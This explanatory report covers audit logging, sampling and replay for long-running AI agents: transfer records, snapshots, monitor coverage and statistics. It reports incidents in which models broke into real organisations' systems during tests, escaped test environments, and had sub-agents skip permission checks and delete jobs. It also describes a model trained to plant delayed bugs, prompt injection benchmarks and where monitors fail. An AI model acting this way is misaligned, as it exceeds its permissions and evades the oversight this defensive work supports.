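| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored environment, transcript and memory, tied to the model server's cache; effects that had already taken place |
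| Delegation | A sub-agent receives a task | The task, data, sources and permissions passed on; the result returned, with its digest and labels |

The records share a format with six groups of fields. A filled example shows how they work. Suppose that on day 45 the payment assistant is working through a backlog of invoices. The office manager has told it to ask before paying any new supplier, and to ignore duplicate invoices. The context then grows too long, and the harness compacts it:

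| Group of fields | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Event and time | Compaction; step 212 of run 45; 14:32:07 by the harness's clock; digest of the previous record |
| Actor and authority | Harness; responsible person: office manager; approval 17, "pay due invoices", used three times |
| Input | Pieces 1 to 180, each with an identifier and digest; the manager's messages labelled trusted, suppliers' emails untrusted |
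| Output | Piece 181, the summary, with its digest; labelled untrusted; pointer to the full transcript and its digest |
| Checks | Invoice numbers: 11 of 12 kept, number 3298 dropped (text match). User rules: 1 of 2 kept, "ask before paying a new supplier" dropped (model's judgement; its prompt and output stored separately) |
| Snapshots and server cache | Not used; this group applies to actions and rollbacks |

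If the assistant pays a new supplier at step 230 without asking, an auditor can find the cause in this one record. The harness can also use it immediately. Shah and Kathrotia propose a fixed check that blocks or repairs a summary if it omits a user's rule. They would extract those rules from trusted messages before any untrusted text enters the context, so that a malicious email can't alter the list.

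Invoice numbers can be checked with a text comparison alone, but checking rules needs a model, because a good summary may express a rule in different words. That model can make mistakes, and storing its prompt and output lets an auditor check its results. It would be sensible to also record the name and version of the model that wrote the summary, which the six groups don't mention, because in Chen's tests the choice of summarising model made a large difference to how often agents later broke rules.

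The rollback record covers an influence that a perfect copy of the model's input would miss. A server can save work by keeping the numerical values it computed for earlier text, known as the KV cache. If the harness abandons a line of work and restores the agent's files and transcript, the server may still hold values from the abandoned text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open-weight models in which these leftover values changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was not in the request. Rebuilding the cache corrected the decision in every affected case.

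They expect the problem mainly where a server keeps its state across an aborted turn, so it may be rare elsewhere. Where it does occur, the recorded text, settings and model version don't account for everything an output depended on. When a commercial provider hides its cache, the harness can record that the cache's state is unknown. After a rollback, it can resend the prompt without relying on anything stored on the server, or change the prompt's opening so that the server can't reuse the cache.

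Writing the records takes very little time. In 20,000 test calls, the median delay was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of record and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth, compaction. Checks that call a model take far longer, so an operator might reserve them for compactions and memory writes.

### How well do transfer records locate faults?

Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 constructed runs. Half were normal, and included approved actions that needed special permission, compactions, memory consolidations, delegations and clean rollbacks. The other half contained faults from six families, with 20 runs in each:

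- malicious instructions in outside content that carried a forged source;
- user rules lost in compaction;
- memories that gained authority when a process merged them;
- an old approval used again after a rollback;
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place;
- a sub-agent that broke limits on its permissions or data.

They compared their records with standard spans for generative AI and with a log of tool calls only:

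| Record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The full records located the faulty step in 118 of 120 runs, compared with 13 for standard spans and 20 for tool logs. The spans produced many false alarms because they held no lasting record of approvals, so an approved action looked the same as an unapproved one. The version without model-based checks missed only the cases where a summary lost a rule but kept every name and number.

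Removing the content identifiers reduced accuracy the most, to 48.3%. Accuracy fell to 65.0% without the approval and cache fields and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons. An operator with limited time could reasonably start by recording the identifiers.

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the schema, and each family of faults corresponds to something the schema records. The test therefore shows that a log with the right field can reveal the fault that field is meant to catch, whereas standard spans failed to. It doesn't show how many real failures are of these kinds. For example, a model can read the right invoice and type the wrong amount without any transfer being faulty.

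Real failures have been much harder to diagnose, at least from ordinary logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of multi-agent failures on which the best of three early methods found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with 98.3%, because the benchmark's logs lacked transfer records and the methods were different. A better test would add transfer records to a working system, wait for unplanned failures, and have people establish the causes independently. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that live systems still need this kind of evaluation.

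The comparison also concerns fields more than formats. Existing tracing software can carry transfer records as spans, so a company can adopt them without replacing its tools. It would still have to deal with full queues and spans that never finish.

### Snapshots and the cost of storage

An operator could avoid much of this design work by saving the model's whole input at every call, but the logs would be large. At roughly four bytes per token, a context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 400 kB, so 1,000 calls would need about 400 MB. Nearly all of that would be repetition, because each call's input is mostly the same as the last one's.

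A cheaper method is to save the full context occasionally and only the changes in between. Let $N$ be the number of calls, $d$ the size of the change at each call, $s$ the size of a snapshot and $k$ the number of calls between snapshots. The storage needed is about

$$N\left(d + \frac{s}{k}\right)$$

With 2 kB of changes per call and a snapshot every 100 calls, a log of 1,000 calls takes 6 MB, of which 2 MB is changes and 4 MB is the ten snapshots. To recover the context at call 250, an auditor would load the last snapshot before that call and apply the later changes in order through call 250.

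Longer gaps between snapshots save space but make the log more fragile, because losing one change spoils every reconstruction until the next snapshot:

| Calls between snapshots | Storage for 1,000 calls | Calls affected by one lost change, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 MB | 5 |
| 100 | 6 MB | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 MB | 500 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 saves less than 4 MB but makes a lost entry ten times as damaging, which isn't worthwhile for most operators.

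The 2 kB per call allows for about 500 tokens of new text. Over 1,000 calls that comes to 500,000 tokens, five times the size of the context in the example, so the harness would have to shorten the context several times. A compaction may remove most of the context, but the recorded change can still be small because it only has to identify the removed pieces and include the text of the summary. Large tool results are a bigger problem because one 200 kB web page takes up as much space as 100 ordinary changes, although the operator has to store it only once.

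The snapshot also has to include the memory store, the schedules, the permissions and the agent's files, because a copy of the context isn't enough to recover them. ISO/IEC gives memory usage, model state and active components as examples of what a snapshot can capture. These are more useful to an engineer looking for a technical fault than to an auditor tracing a payment.

A log that holds only snapshots misses any change that is reversed before the next one. If the firm saved the assistant's permissions hourly, on the hour, the log would not show a permission granted at 10:05 and withdrawn at 10:40. A fixed schedule can also waste space on periods when nothing happened. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which most of an agent's turns changed nothing that a recovery would need. Checkpoints saved after the turns that did change files or processes made it possible to restore the agent's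 local state in cases where rewinding the conversation had failed.

Even a full set of snapshots and changes shows what the system's state was, but not why it changed. An auditor could see that the old account number disappeared from memory at 03:00 on day 41, but not that a merge job had kept a number from a particular email instead. Transfer records supply the reason for the change.

Transfer records add little to storage costs. Those in Shah and Kathrotia's test averaged 524 bytes, so 1,000 of them take about half a megabyte. But a single model call can involve several transfers. If each call assembles a context, takes an action and receives a result, the three records come to about 1.6 kB, or 1.6 MB over 1,000 calls. The records contain mostly digests, labels and pointers, so the operator needs to store the text as well.

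The best choice for most text-based agents is probably to combine a single append-only store for the text, transfer records that connect its contents, and a snapshot about every 100 calls to speed up reconstruction. The list of events would then only need to help a person decide which entries to look at first. On the figures above, this would take about 7.6 MB per 1,000 calls. An agent that made 1,000 calls a day would fill less than 3 GB in a year, compared with 146 GB for a full copy of every context. Storage space is therefore a weak reason to leave an agent's text out of its audit log, though privacy may be a good reason.

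Storage needs are different for agents that work through a screen. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that saving full screenshots for 1,000 transfers takes hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. The harness usually can't retake a screenshot later because the screen will have changed. The operator can save space by storing cropped regions or only the differences between frames, but this risks cutting out something that influenced the model.

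### What stays outside the log

All four designs depend on the logging software being placed where it can observe the effects of an agent's actions. Suppose a coding agent runs a script called build.sh. The harness records the command and the text that the script returns. If the script also uploads a file to another server, or sets up a job to run every night, that text may not mention either event. The log would then record the action accurately but omit its most important effects. Shah and Kathrotia list such unlogged channels as an open problem, since an attacker who controls what an agent reads could steer it towards one. An attacker could also flood the harness with events until the log overflows.

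Agents can also use the outside world as memory. For example, an agent might leave a comment in a code file on Monday and act on it on Thursday. The harness would log one action and one observation, but it might record the comment as new outside information even though the agent wrote it. To link the two events, the harness would have to track the contents of every file the agent changes, or compare what the agent reads with what it wrote earlier.

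An auditor can find some of these gaps by comparing records collected in two places. In their review of agent logging, Wang and colleagues distinguish methods built into the agent's software from methods that intercept traffic at a boundary, such as a network gateway. If the gateway log shows an upload at 14:32 and the harness log has no matching action, the auditor knows that something bypassed the harness. The gateway log may not show why, and it does not record activity that stays on the agent's machine.

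Digests can also reveal changes made outside the harness. If someone edits one of the assistant's notes by hand, the log will have no memory-write record of the edit, but the note's digest at the next context assembly will differ from the last one recorded. The auditor would learn roughly when the note changed, but not who changed it.

Other events go unrecorded because nobody thought of them. ISO/IEC concedes in the draft's introduction that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and that what matters can change as the system's users and surroundings do. A list of triggers has this problem most obviously, but so does the list of eight transfers. If a provider quietly replaces the model behind an unchanged name, no information moves between the agent's stores, so no transfer record is required. A broad snapshot is more likely to catch an unexpected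 change, because the operator has to choose what to copy but doesn't have to predict which part of it will matter.

After an incident, the operator can add the missing event to the list, but the log will include it only from that day on. If the agent has already run for a year, the log will have no record of such events from that year.

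## How can continuous operation be sampled?

Storing everything a text agent reads and writes is cheap, but reviewing it all is expensive. Sampling can save storage or reviewers' time. An operator who is short of storage has to delete part of the record permanently, while one who is short of reviewers can keep everything, check part of it now and return to the rest when a new question comes up.

By July 2026, Anthropic had stored evidence of three security incidents but had not given the records enough attention to notice it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 stored runs of its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure that some OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. In six runs, which made up the three incidents, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The search began on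 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence was easy to find once someone knew what to look for. But the earliest incident dated from April, and the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the company for missing it for about three months.

There were too many of those runs for any team to read them all. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its researchers review about 50 agent runs by hand each week. At that rate, reviewing 141,006 runs would take 54 years.

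Storage is less often a reason to sample. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide for developers, suggests considering sampling when a system produces 1,000 or more traces a second, and advises against it at tens of small traces a second or fewer. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day averages only one every 86 seconds. A company with a huge number of agents, or with one agent that watches a camera, may still have to delete some of its records.

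### Sessions, events, moments and windows

An operator who wants to check a tenth of a record can pick a tenth of the sessions or a tenth of the log entries. The operator can also pick random moments and look at whatever the agent was doing then, or pick whole windows of time, such as one hour in ten.

Sampling by run and sampling by minute can give very different results. Suppose an agent completes 99 runs of one minute each and one run of 1,000 minutes. A randomly chosen run has a 1% chance of being the long one, but a randomly chosen minute has a 91% chance of falling within it, because the long run accounts for 1,000 of the 1,099 minutes. If only the long run has a fault, a company could accurately report either that 1% of runs were faulty or that the agent spent 91% of its time in a faulty run.

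Published rates can leave it unclear how many runs were affected. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 documentation for Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). If every run had 1,000 completions, a rate of 0.01% could mean that anywhere from 0.01% to 10% of runs contained an attempt, depending on whether the attempts were concentrated in a few runs or spread one to a run.

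Reviewers who sample by the minute can still estimate how many runs are faulty if they weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that a single draw picks run $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that run has a fault and 0 if it doesn't. After $n$ draws, the estimated number of faulty runs is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

A draw counts as 1,099 runs if it selects a short run and about 1.1 runs if it selects the long one. Suppose nine of ten draws select the long run and one selects a short run. The estimated number of faulty runs is $(9 \times 1.099)/10$, or about 0.99. Setting every $y_i$ to 1 gives the estimated total number of runs, $(9 \times 1.099 + 1{,}099)/10$, or about 111. The estimated fault rate is therefore 0.9%, close to the true 1%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 90%.

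The correction is right on average but can be badly off in a small sample. There is a 39% chance that all ten draws fall in the long run, in which case the reviewers would estimate that the agent had completed about one run and that this run was faulty.

The operator also has to store the selection probability with each record. Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry* explains how developers added this to ordinary software monitoring. Charts of traffic volume had been wrong because sampled traces didn't include their probability. Each sampled trace now includes it, so the monitoring software can estimate how many original traces it represents. But weighting the sampled records can't correct for a run that had no chance of selection, because that run never enters the sample.

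### Why sampling single events breaks up patterns

Many failures can be understood only as a sequence of events. The doubtful payment on day 60 was the last of five steps that began with an email on day 23. If a logger keeps each event independently with probability $p$, it keeps all $k$ steps with probability $p^k$. With 10% sampling, it would keep all five steps once in 100,000 times. An auditor would usually have none of the five events, and sometimes one, which would look ordinary on its own.

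Misuse can also be spread over many events. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic argues that a cyberattack campaign may include no single request that looks harmful. The company had to examine many requests together to catch several attacks that used a customer's stolen account or key.

Sampling whole traces helps, because every span in a trace is then kept or dropped together. The most common method OpenTelemetry describes does this by basing the decision on the trace's identifier. But the five steps of the payment happened on three different days, and if each day had its own trace, 10% sampling would keep all three only once in 1,000 times. The firm could instead sample by supplier, keeping every record about a random tenth of its suppliers. It would then keep all five steps 10% of the time,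 provided the clean-up job also recorded which supplier it was dealing with.

Time windows keep neighbouring events together without requiring a shared identifier. Suppose the operator divides time into windows of width $W$ and keeps each with probability $p$. A pattern of length $L$, shorter than $W$, fits inside one window only if it starts within the first $W - L$ of it. If the pattern is equally likely to start at any time, the chance of keeping all of it in one window is

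$$p\left(1 - \frac{L}{W}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to a sample of 10% of the time:

| Window | Chance of keeping a 5-minute pattern | Chance of keeping a 37-day pattern | Windows kept per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5.0% | 0% | 5,256 |
| 1 hour | 9.2% | 0% | 876 |
| 1 day | 10.0% | 0% | 37 |
| 90 days | 10.0% | 5.9% | 0.4 |

Keeping 10% of hourly windows would capture a five-minute pattern about 9,000 times as often as keeping 10% of events would capture a five-step one, for roughly the same storage. The 37 days between the email and the payment are much harder to cover. Windows of 90 days are long enough, but there are only about four in a year, so at the same 10% rate the operator would keep none in two years out of three. For patterns this slow, following the provenance links between records works better than sampling by time.

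Event sampling is still a good way to count things. A thousand events sampled from across a year give a better estimate of how often the agent sends email than a thousand consecutive events from one afternoon, when it may have been working through a mailing list.

### What does it mean to find nothing?

Reviewers often check a sample and find no faults. If they check $n$ independent records and the true fault rate is $q$, the chance of finding none is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

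$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 1,000 records gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 0.3%.

If reviewers had read a random 1,000 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, they would have had a 96% chance of missing all six break-ins. Finding none would have let them rule out only a rate above 0.3%, which still allows about 420 bad runs. Faults this rare call for a search, because random reading is better suited to common ones.

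The rule also assumes that the records are independent, but events in one long run are not independent. If compaction drops a user's instruction, every later call in that run uses the same faulty summary. If the summary keeps the instruction, a thousand later calls that follow it are closer to one successful test than to a thousand.

A standard adjustment reduces $n$ to an effective sample size. With $m$ events from each run and a correlation of $\rho$ between events in the same run,

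$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 calls, 1,000 from each of ten runs, and find no faults. If the calls were independent, the upper limit on the fault rate would be 0.03%. If calls within a run have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 99 and the limit rises to roughly 3%. If the calls in a run always succeed or fail together, there are only ten independent results and the exact limit is 26%. An agent that has run without a break for a year is a single run, so by this method its record provides very little evidence about how a second copy would behave.

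Faults can also cluster. Four of the six break-ins that Anthropic found came from repeated runs of the same test, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. These four are better evidence of a problem with that test than of four separate failures.

### Deciding at the start or after the end

OpenTelemetry distinguishes two times at which software can decide whether to keep a trace. In head sampling, the software decides as early as possible, usually at random. This is efficient and easy to configure, but it can't guarantee that every trace with an error will be kept, because the software decides before the error happens.

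Tail sampling waits until all or most of a trace's spans are available, then applies rules such as keeping every trace with an error or an unusually long delay. The sampler must store the spans while it waits. OpenTelemetry warns that this can take dozens or even hundreds of machines in a large system, and that an overloaded sampler may have to fall back on a simpler method.

Tail sampling also needs the trace to end. In the usual procedure, as the monitoring company Datadog describes it, the sampler holds a trace's spans in memory until the trace appears complete. By default, it decides after 30 seconds whether to keep the trace, even if more spans may still arrive. That is long enough for a web request, but an agent that works normally for an hour and then deletes the wrong files would look healthy after 30 seconds. By the time it deleted the files, the sampler might already have discarded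 the record of how the job began.

A longer wait only postpones the problem, since a permanent process never finishes. The operator can instead create artificial ends, for instance by deciding what to keep at the close of each wake-up, at each compaction or once a day, but any such cut can still separate a cause from its effect. OpenTelemetry also mentions sending the unsampled data to cheap storage in case someone needs it later, which is probably better for text.

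### Recorders that overwrite themselves

Aircraft and cars have long had recorders that run continuously and overwrite their oldest data with new data. A recording survives only if something stops the recorder or copies the data elsewhere.

A cockpit voice recorder runs for as long as the aircraft has power. In a serious crash the power fails, which stops the recorder and preserves the audio from before the crash. After a lesser incident, the crew has to switch the recorder off before it overwrites the audio.

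In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet, passing over two aircraft on the ground. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio, so investigators had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions. US accident investigators listed 14 cases of overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and later reported at least 14 more.

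In response, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum recording loop from 2 hours to 25 for newly built aircraft. The original recorders of 1966 held 30 minutes. The rule covers airliners built since May 2025 and smaller aircraft built from 2027 or 2029, depending on their weight. The FAA estimates that the longer recorder costs at most $5,209 more per aircraft.

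A loop preserves the evidence only if it still holds the first relevant event when someone stops it. If that event happens $L$ before the harm and someone notices the harm $D$ after it occurs, the loop must cover at least $L + D$. For the payment assistant, $L$ is 37 days and $D$ is the three weeks between the payment and the supplier's complaint, so the loop must cover at least 58 days. A 30-day loop would still contain the payment, but not the email or the merge.

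*Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes the automatic trigger used in cars. The recorder holds the latest readings of speed, braking and steering in temporary memory, and writes them to permanent memory when a crash exceeds a set severity or an airbag deploys. A capacitor supplies power for this, since the crash may have cut off the battery. An agent's harness needs a similar precaution, because a software crash that should trigger a save could also erase the buffer.

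The rule extends the recording from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten. NHTSA chose 20 seconds based on data from real driving. The 5-second recording missed the start of evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes and 88% of road departures, while 20 seconds covered drivers' actions in 90% of the cases studied. An AI operator could choose a buffer length the same way, by checking how far back investigators had to look in past incidents.

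Manufacturers got a delay because compliance requires a redesign. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), 25% of a large manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, and 100% from September 2031.

### Audio, video and screenshots

Overwriting buffers make most sense for AI systems that listen or watch, because these produce far more data than text agents do. The figures below assume continuous operation with typical quality settings:

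| Record | Assumed rate | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text agent with the combined log described earlier | 1,000 calls a day | 7.6 MB | 2.8 GB |
| Compressed speech | 24 kilobits per second | 259 MB | 95 GB |
| Uncompressed speech | 16,000 two-byte samples per second | 2.8 GB | 1 TB |
| Screenshots | One 500 kB image every 5 seconds | 8.6 GB | 3.2 TB |
| Video | 4 megabits per second | 43 GB | 16 TB |

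One camera produces more than 5,000 times as much data as the text agent, and watching a year of its footage would take 8,760 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Both storage and reviewers' time are therefore scarce. Privacy law may also prevent the operator from keeping all the footage.

A mixed design takes much less storage than keeping all the video. Suppose the operator keeps the last 25 hours in a loop, which takes 45 GB. The operator also saves 15 minutes of footage each time a trigger fires, which happens five times a day, and a random 2% of all ten-minute windows. The triggered clips add up to 821 GB a year and the random windows to 315 GB, so the total with the loop is about 1.2 TB instead of 16 TB. The random windows are the only lasting record of times when no trigger fired.

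Saving images at fixed intervals can miss brief events. If a warning appears on an agent's screen for two seconds and the operator saves a screenshot every ten, the chance of capturing it is only 20%. It is safer to save every image that the harness sends to the model. The same applies to cameras. A model that receives one compressed 100 kB frame per second takes in 8.6 GB a day, a fifth the size of the full video, and those frames are exactly what the model received from the camera. An auditor would need the full video to check what the model missed between frames.

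### How AI companies review their own traffic

AI companies combine random sampling with triggers. Anthropic's April report gives unusually detailed figures for the company's internal use of its models, though they apply to most staff rather than all. One automated monitor reads only the model's output, and another also reads the prompt:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
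|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | Output only | 100% |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Calls that take an action, from the most common agent harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |
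| Anything the output-only monitor flags | Prompt and output | 100% |

A 25% rate covers more than it seems to, because a run usually contains many actions. If the monitor samples each action independently with probability $s$, the chance that it checks at least one of $m$ actions is

$$1 - (1 - s)^m$$

If each action has a 25% chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check is 94% for a run with ten actions and 25% for a run with one. If each action has a 0.2% chance, a run with 100 actions has an 82% chance of no checks at all. Long runs are therefore more likely to be sampled, as they are when a minute is picked at random. A prompt from late in a run also contains much of what came before it, at least until compaction removes it.

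The monitors flag about 1% of this traffic, which is still too much for people to read. A further automated stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. A summarising tool then passes the most worrying cases to researchers. Anthropic tested this stage by inserting five transcripts of simulated misbehaviour into one day's traffic, and four reached a researcher.

Automated monitors also miss more when transcripts are long. On one set of difficult test cases, the current version of the monitor caught 87% of the bad transcripts. That fell to 63% with 200,000 tokens of harmless text before the bad part, and to 32% with another 200,000 after it. Anthropic notes that the last figure is less relevant to its own set-up, where the monitor checks each transcript many times. The drop is still a good reason to have a monitor read an agent's year-long log in short windows.

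SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI had a monitor check tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. By the rule of three, zero in 10 million gives an upper limit of 0.3 per million, but that limit applies only to behaviour the monitor can recognise. The limit would double if the monitor caught only half of all serious cases, and the zero count would give no limit if it caught none.

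Companies can also study usage in aggregate, without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis of Claude Code covered roughly 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months, or 1.7 sessions per person. Since users average 20 hours a week with the tool, the study presumably included only a small fraction of each person's sessions. Such a sample can show which kinds of work are growing, but it would rarely catch a problem that develops over one person's successive sessions.

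### Triggers find what they were set to find

Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this is because the later stage screened for more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

In another case, described in ai.rud.is's account of the August report, an employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company learned of these agents only because of the damage. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. These runs could not have been sampled, so no sampling rate or weighting applied to other runs could have made up for the gap.

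Some behaviour appears only after an agent has been working for long enough. In a test of its own methods, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after the model had worked through several contexts with the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit, a set of tests for harmful tendencies, missed this behaviour, but its monitoring detected the bugs. An audit that starts every test with an empty memory would never trigger such behaviour, however many tests it ran.

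A trigger can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the same setting stopped the system from recording flags. If the company had saved only flagged exchanges, it would have had none of these to search. But it had kept transcripts, and it ran a newer model over what people had written in them. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from people deliberately testing the system, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in those 62.

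In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It now also monitors most other internal use of its frontier agents, and a new classifier can block an attempt to escape a test environment before the action takes place. The classifier is a response to the July incidents, so it too is designed to detect a known problem.

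Reviewers can look for unknown problems by reading some records that no trigger flagged. If Anthropic's researchers set aside 10 of their 50 weekly reviews for this, they would read 520 such runs in a year. Finding nothing wrong would put the rate of missed problems below about 0.6%, which still allows nearly 6,000 bad runs in every million unflagged ones. Rarer problems would probably stay hidden until someone thought to search the stored record for them.

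## How well can past behaviour be reconstructed from the record?

An investigator with a stored log may want to know what an agent did, what text the model had at that moment, or why it acted. Each aim needs different records. For the payment assistant, they would be:

| Aim | Records needed | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Tool calls and results, checked against files and outside services' records | The bank's record shows which account received £1,850 on day 60 |
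| What the model had in front of it | The assembled context, or everything needed to rebuild it | The context contained a note with the new account number |
| Why it acted | The exact context and settings, and access to the same model for tests | Would the assistant have used that account without the note? |

Good records can settle the first two. The third is harder because it depends on what the assistant would have done in other circumstances, and a log records only what the assistant did. An investigator can replay the episode by playing back the recorded outputs or by calling the model again.

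### Playing back the recorded outputs

In playback, a program steps through the episode using the stored model outputs and tool results. It doesn't call the model or any outside system, so the episode comes out the same every time. An investigator can use this to rebuild the agent's files as they stood at, say, step 200. If the rebuilt files differ from the ones the agent left behind, the log is missing something. Playback can't show what the agent would have done if it had read a different note, because every output is fixed.

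Playback can still test something other than the agent, such as a new monitoring rule. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran recorded episodes from public benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing program that checks sequences of events against rules about order and time. Each of their five general rules required approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment or deletion.

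The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in GPT-4o's runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. They also flagged 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%). At these rates, if one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, a reviewer would have to check about 420 flagged runs to find each attack.

The main cause was missing information in the recorded runs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, so the monitor couldn't distinguish approved payments from unapproved ones and flagged both. AgentDojo gives the user only one message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes later. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark whose rules require agents to ask before changing a record, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained the user's permission before the change. Approvals can therefore be recorded if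 someone has a chance to give them. An agent that wakes on a schedule often has nobody to ask, so its log needs to include the standing permission instead.

The AgentDojo runs also had no timestamps, and neither did those from the two other security benchmarks in the study, so they could not be used to check time limits. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own timed logs to demonstrate such a check, using a rule that consent lasts 24 hours. The monitor allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours, though the two logs would be identical without times.

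Checking earlier account records made the monitor more selective. On banking tasks, the general payment rule flagged 44% of harmless runs and detected 79.2% of successful attacks. A narrower rule, which flagged only payments to people who didn't appear in those records, reduced these figures to 24% and 70.0%. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but a larger set from other models confirmed that the narrower rule flagged fewer of them.

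### Finding the step that went wrong

Rules can catch only the faults that someone has described in advance. For other failures, an investigator has to read the log and judge which earlier step was responsible, and that step may have raised no error.

Early attempts to automate this did badly. The 14.2% accuracy mentioned earlier was the best initial result on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failure logs from systems with several agents. Shah and Kathrotia report that DeFA, a newer method published in October 2026, was the most accurate of the methods compared on Who&When. It works backwards from the failure through a graph of which events depended on which. Even models that can read very long inputs were poor at locating the errors people had marked in the traces of TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark.

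Neither benchmark's logs include internal transfers such as compaction and memory writes, so a fault in one may leave no direct evidence in the log. Shah and Kathrotia recorded these transfers and used the records to locate the faulty step in 98.3% of the runs with planted faults.

Intermediate versions of an agent's work also help reconstruct its behaviour. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study of agents that repaired security flaws in software. Some repairs passed the functional tests but left the code vulnerable, and the mistake rarely began at the edit. The judges agreed more on the type of mistake than on the exact turn where it started, and they agreed least when the trace kept only the final file. An operator who saves only the finished work may therefore lose the evidence of how a mistake arose.

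### Calling the model again

To test a possible cause, an investigator can send the recorded context back to the model, with or without a change, and see what it does. The new output may differ from the original even if the investigator changes nothing.

One reason is that models usually choose each token at random from a weighted list. If a rerun has probability $r$ of choosing the original token at each step, the probability of repeating an output of $n$ tokens exactly is

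$$P(\text{same output}) = r^n$$

If each token has a probability of $r = 0.999$ of matching the original, a rerun has only a 37% chance of matching all 1,000 tokens. Investigators therefore compare how often a behaviour occurs over many reruns. Anthropic did this with an internal research model that, after long deliberation, had wrongly concluded that the internet it could reach was a simulation. The model reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns, so a single rerun might not have shown this behaviour.

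Always taking the most likely token removes this randomness, but small numerical differences remain. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change a total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of additions. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, which one is chosen might therefore depend on how busy the server is, and the rest of the output can then differ too.

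Engineers can make inference repeatable by fixing the order of these calculations for every batch size. This slows inference, because the server can't always use the fastest method for its current load. An investigator with an open-weight model can accept the slower speed for a few important reruns, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't control the order. Repeatable inference also gives only one answer per set-up, so it doesn't show how likely the model was to act differently.

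The provider may since have retired the model or replaced it under the same name. Kainan and Hershman's session log has separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model the provider used. In their example, the first field contains "claude-opus-4-8" and the second adds the date 20260701. Without the dated name, an investigator might unknowingly test a later version.

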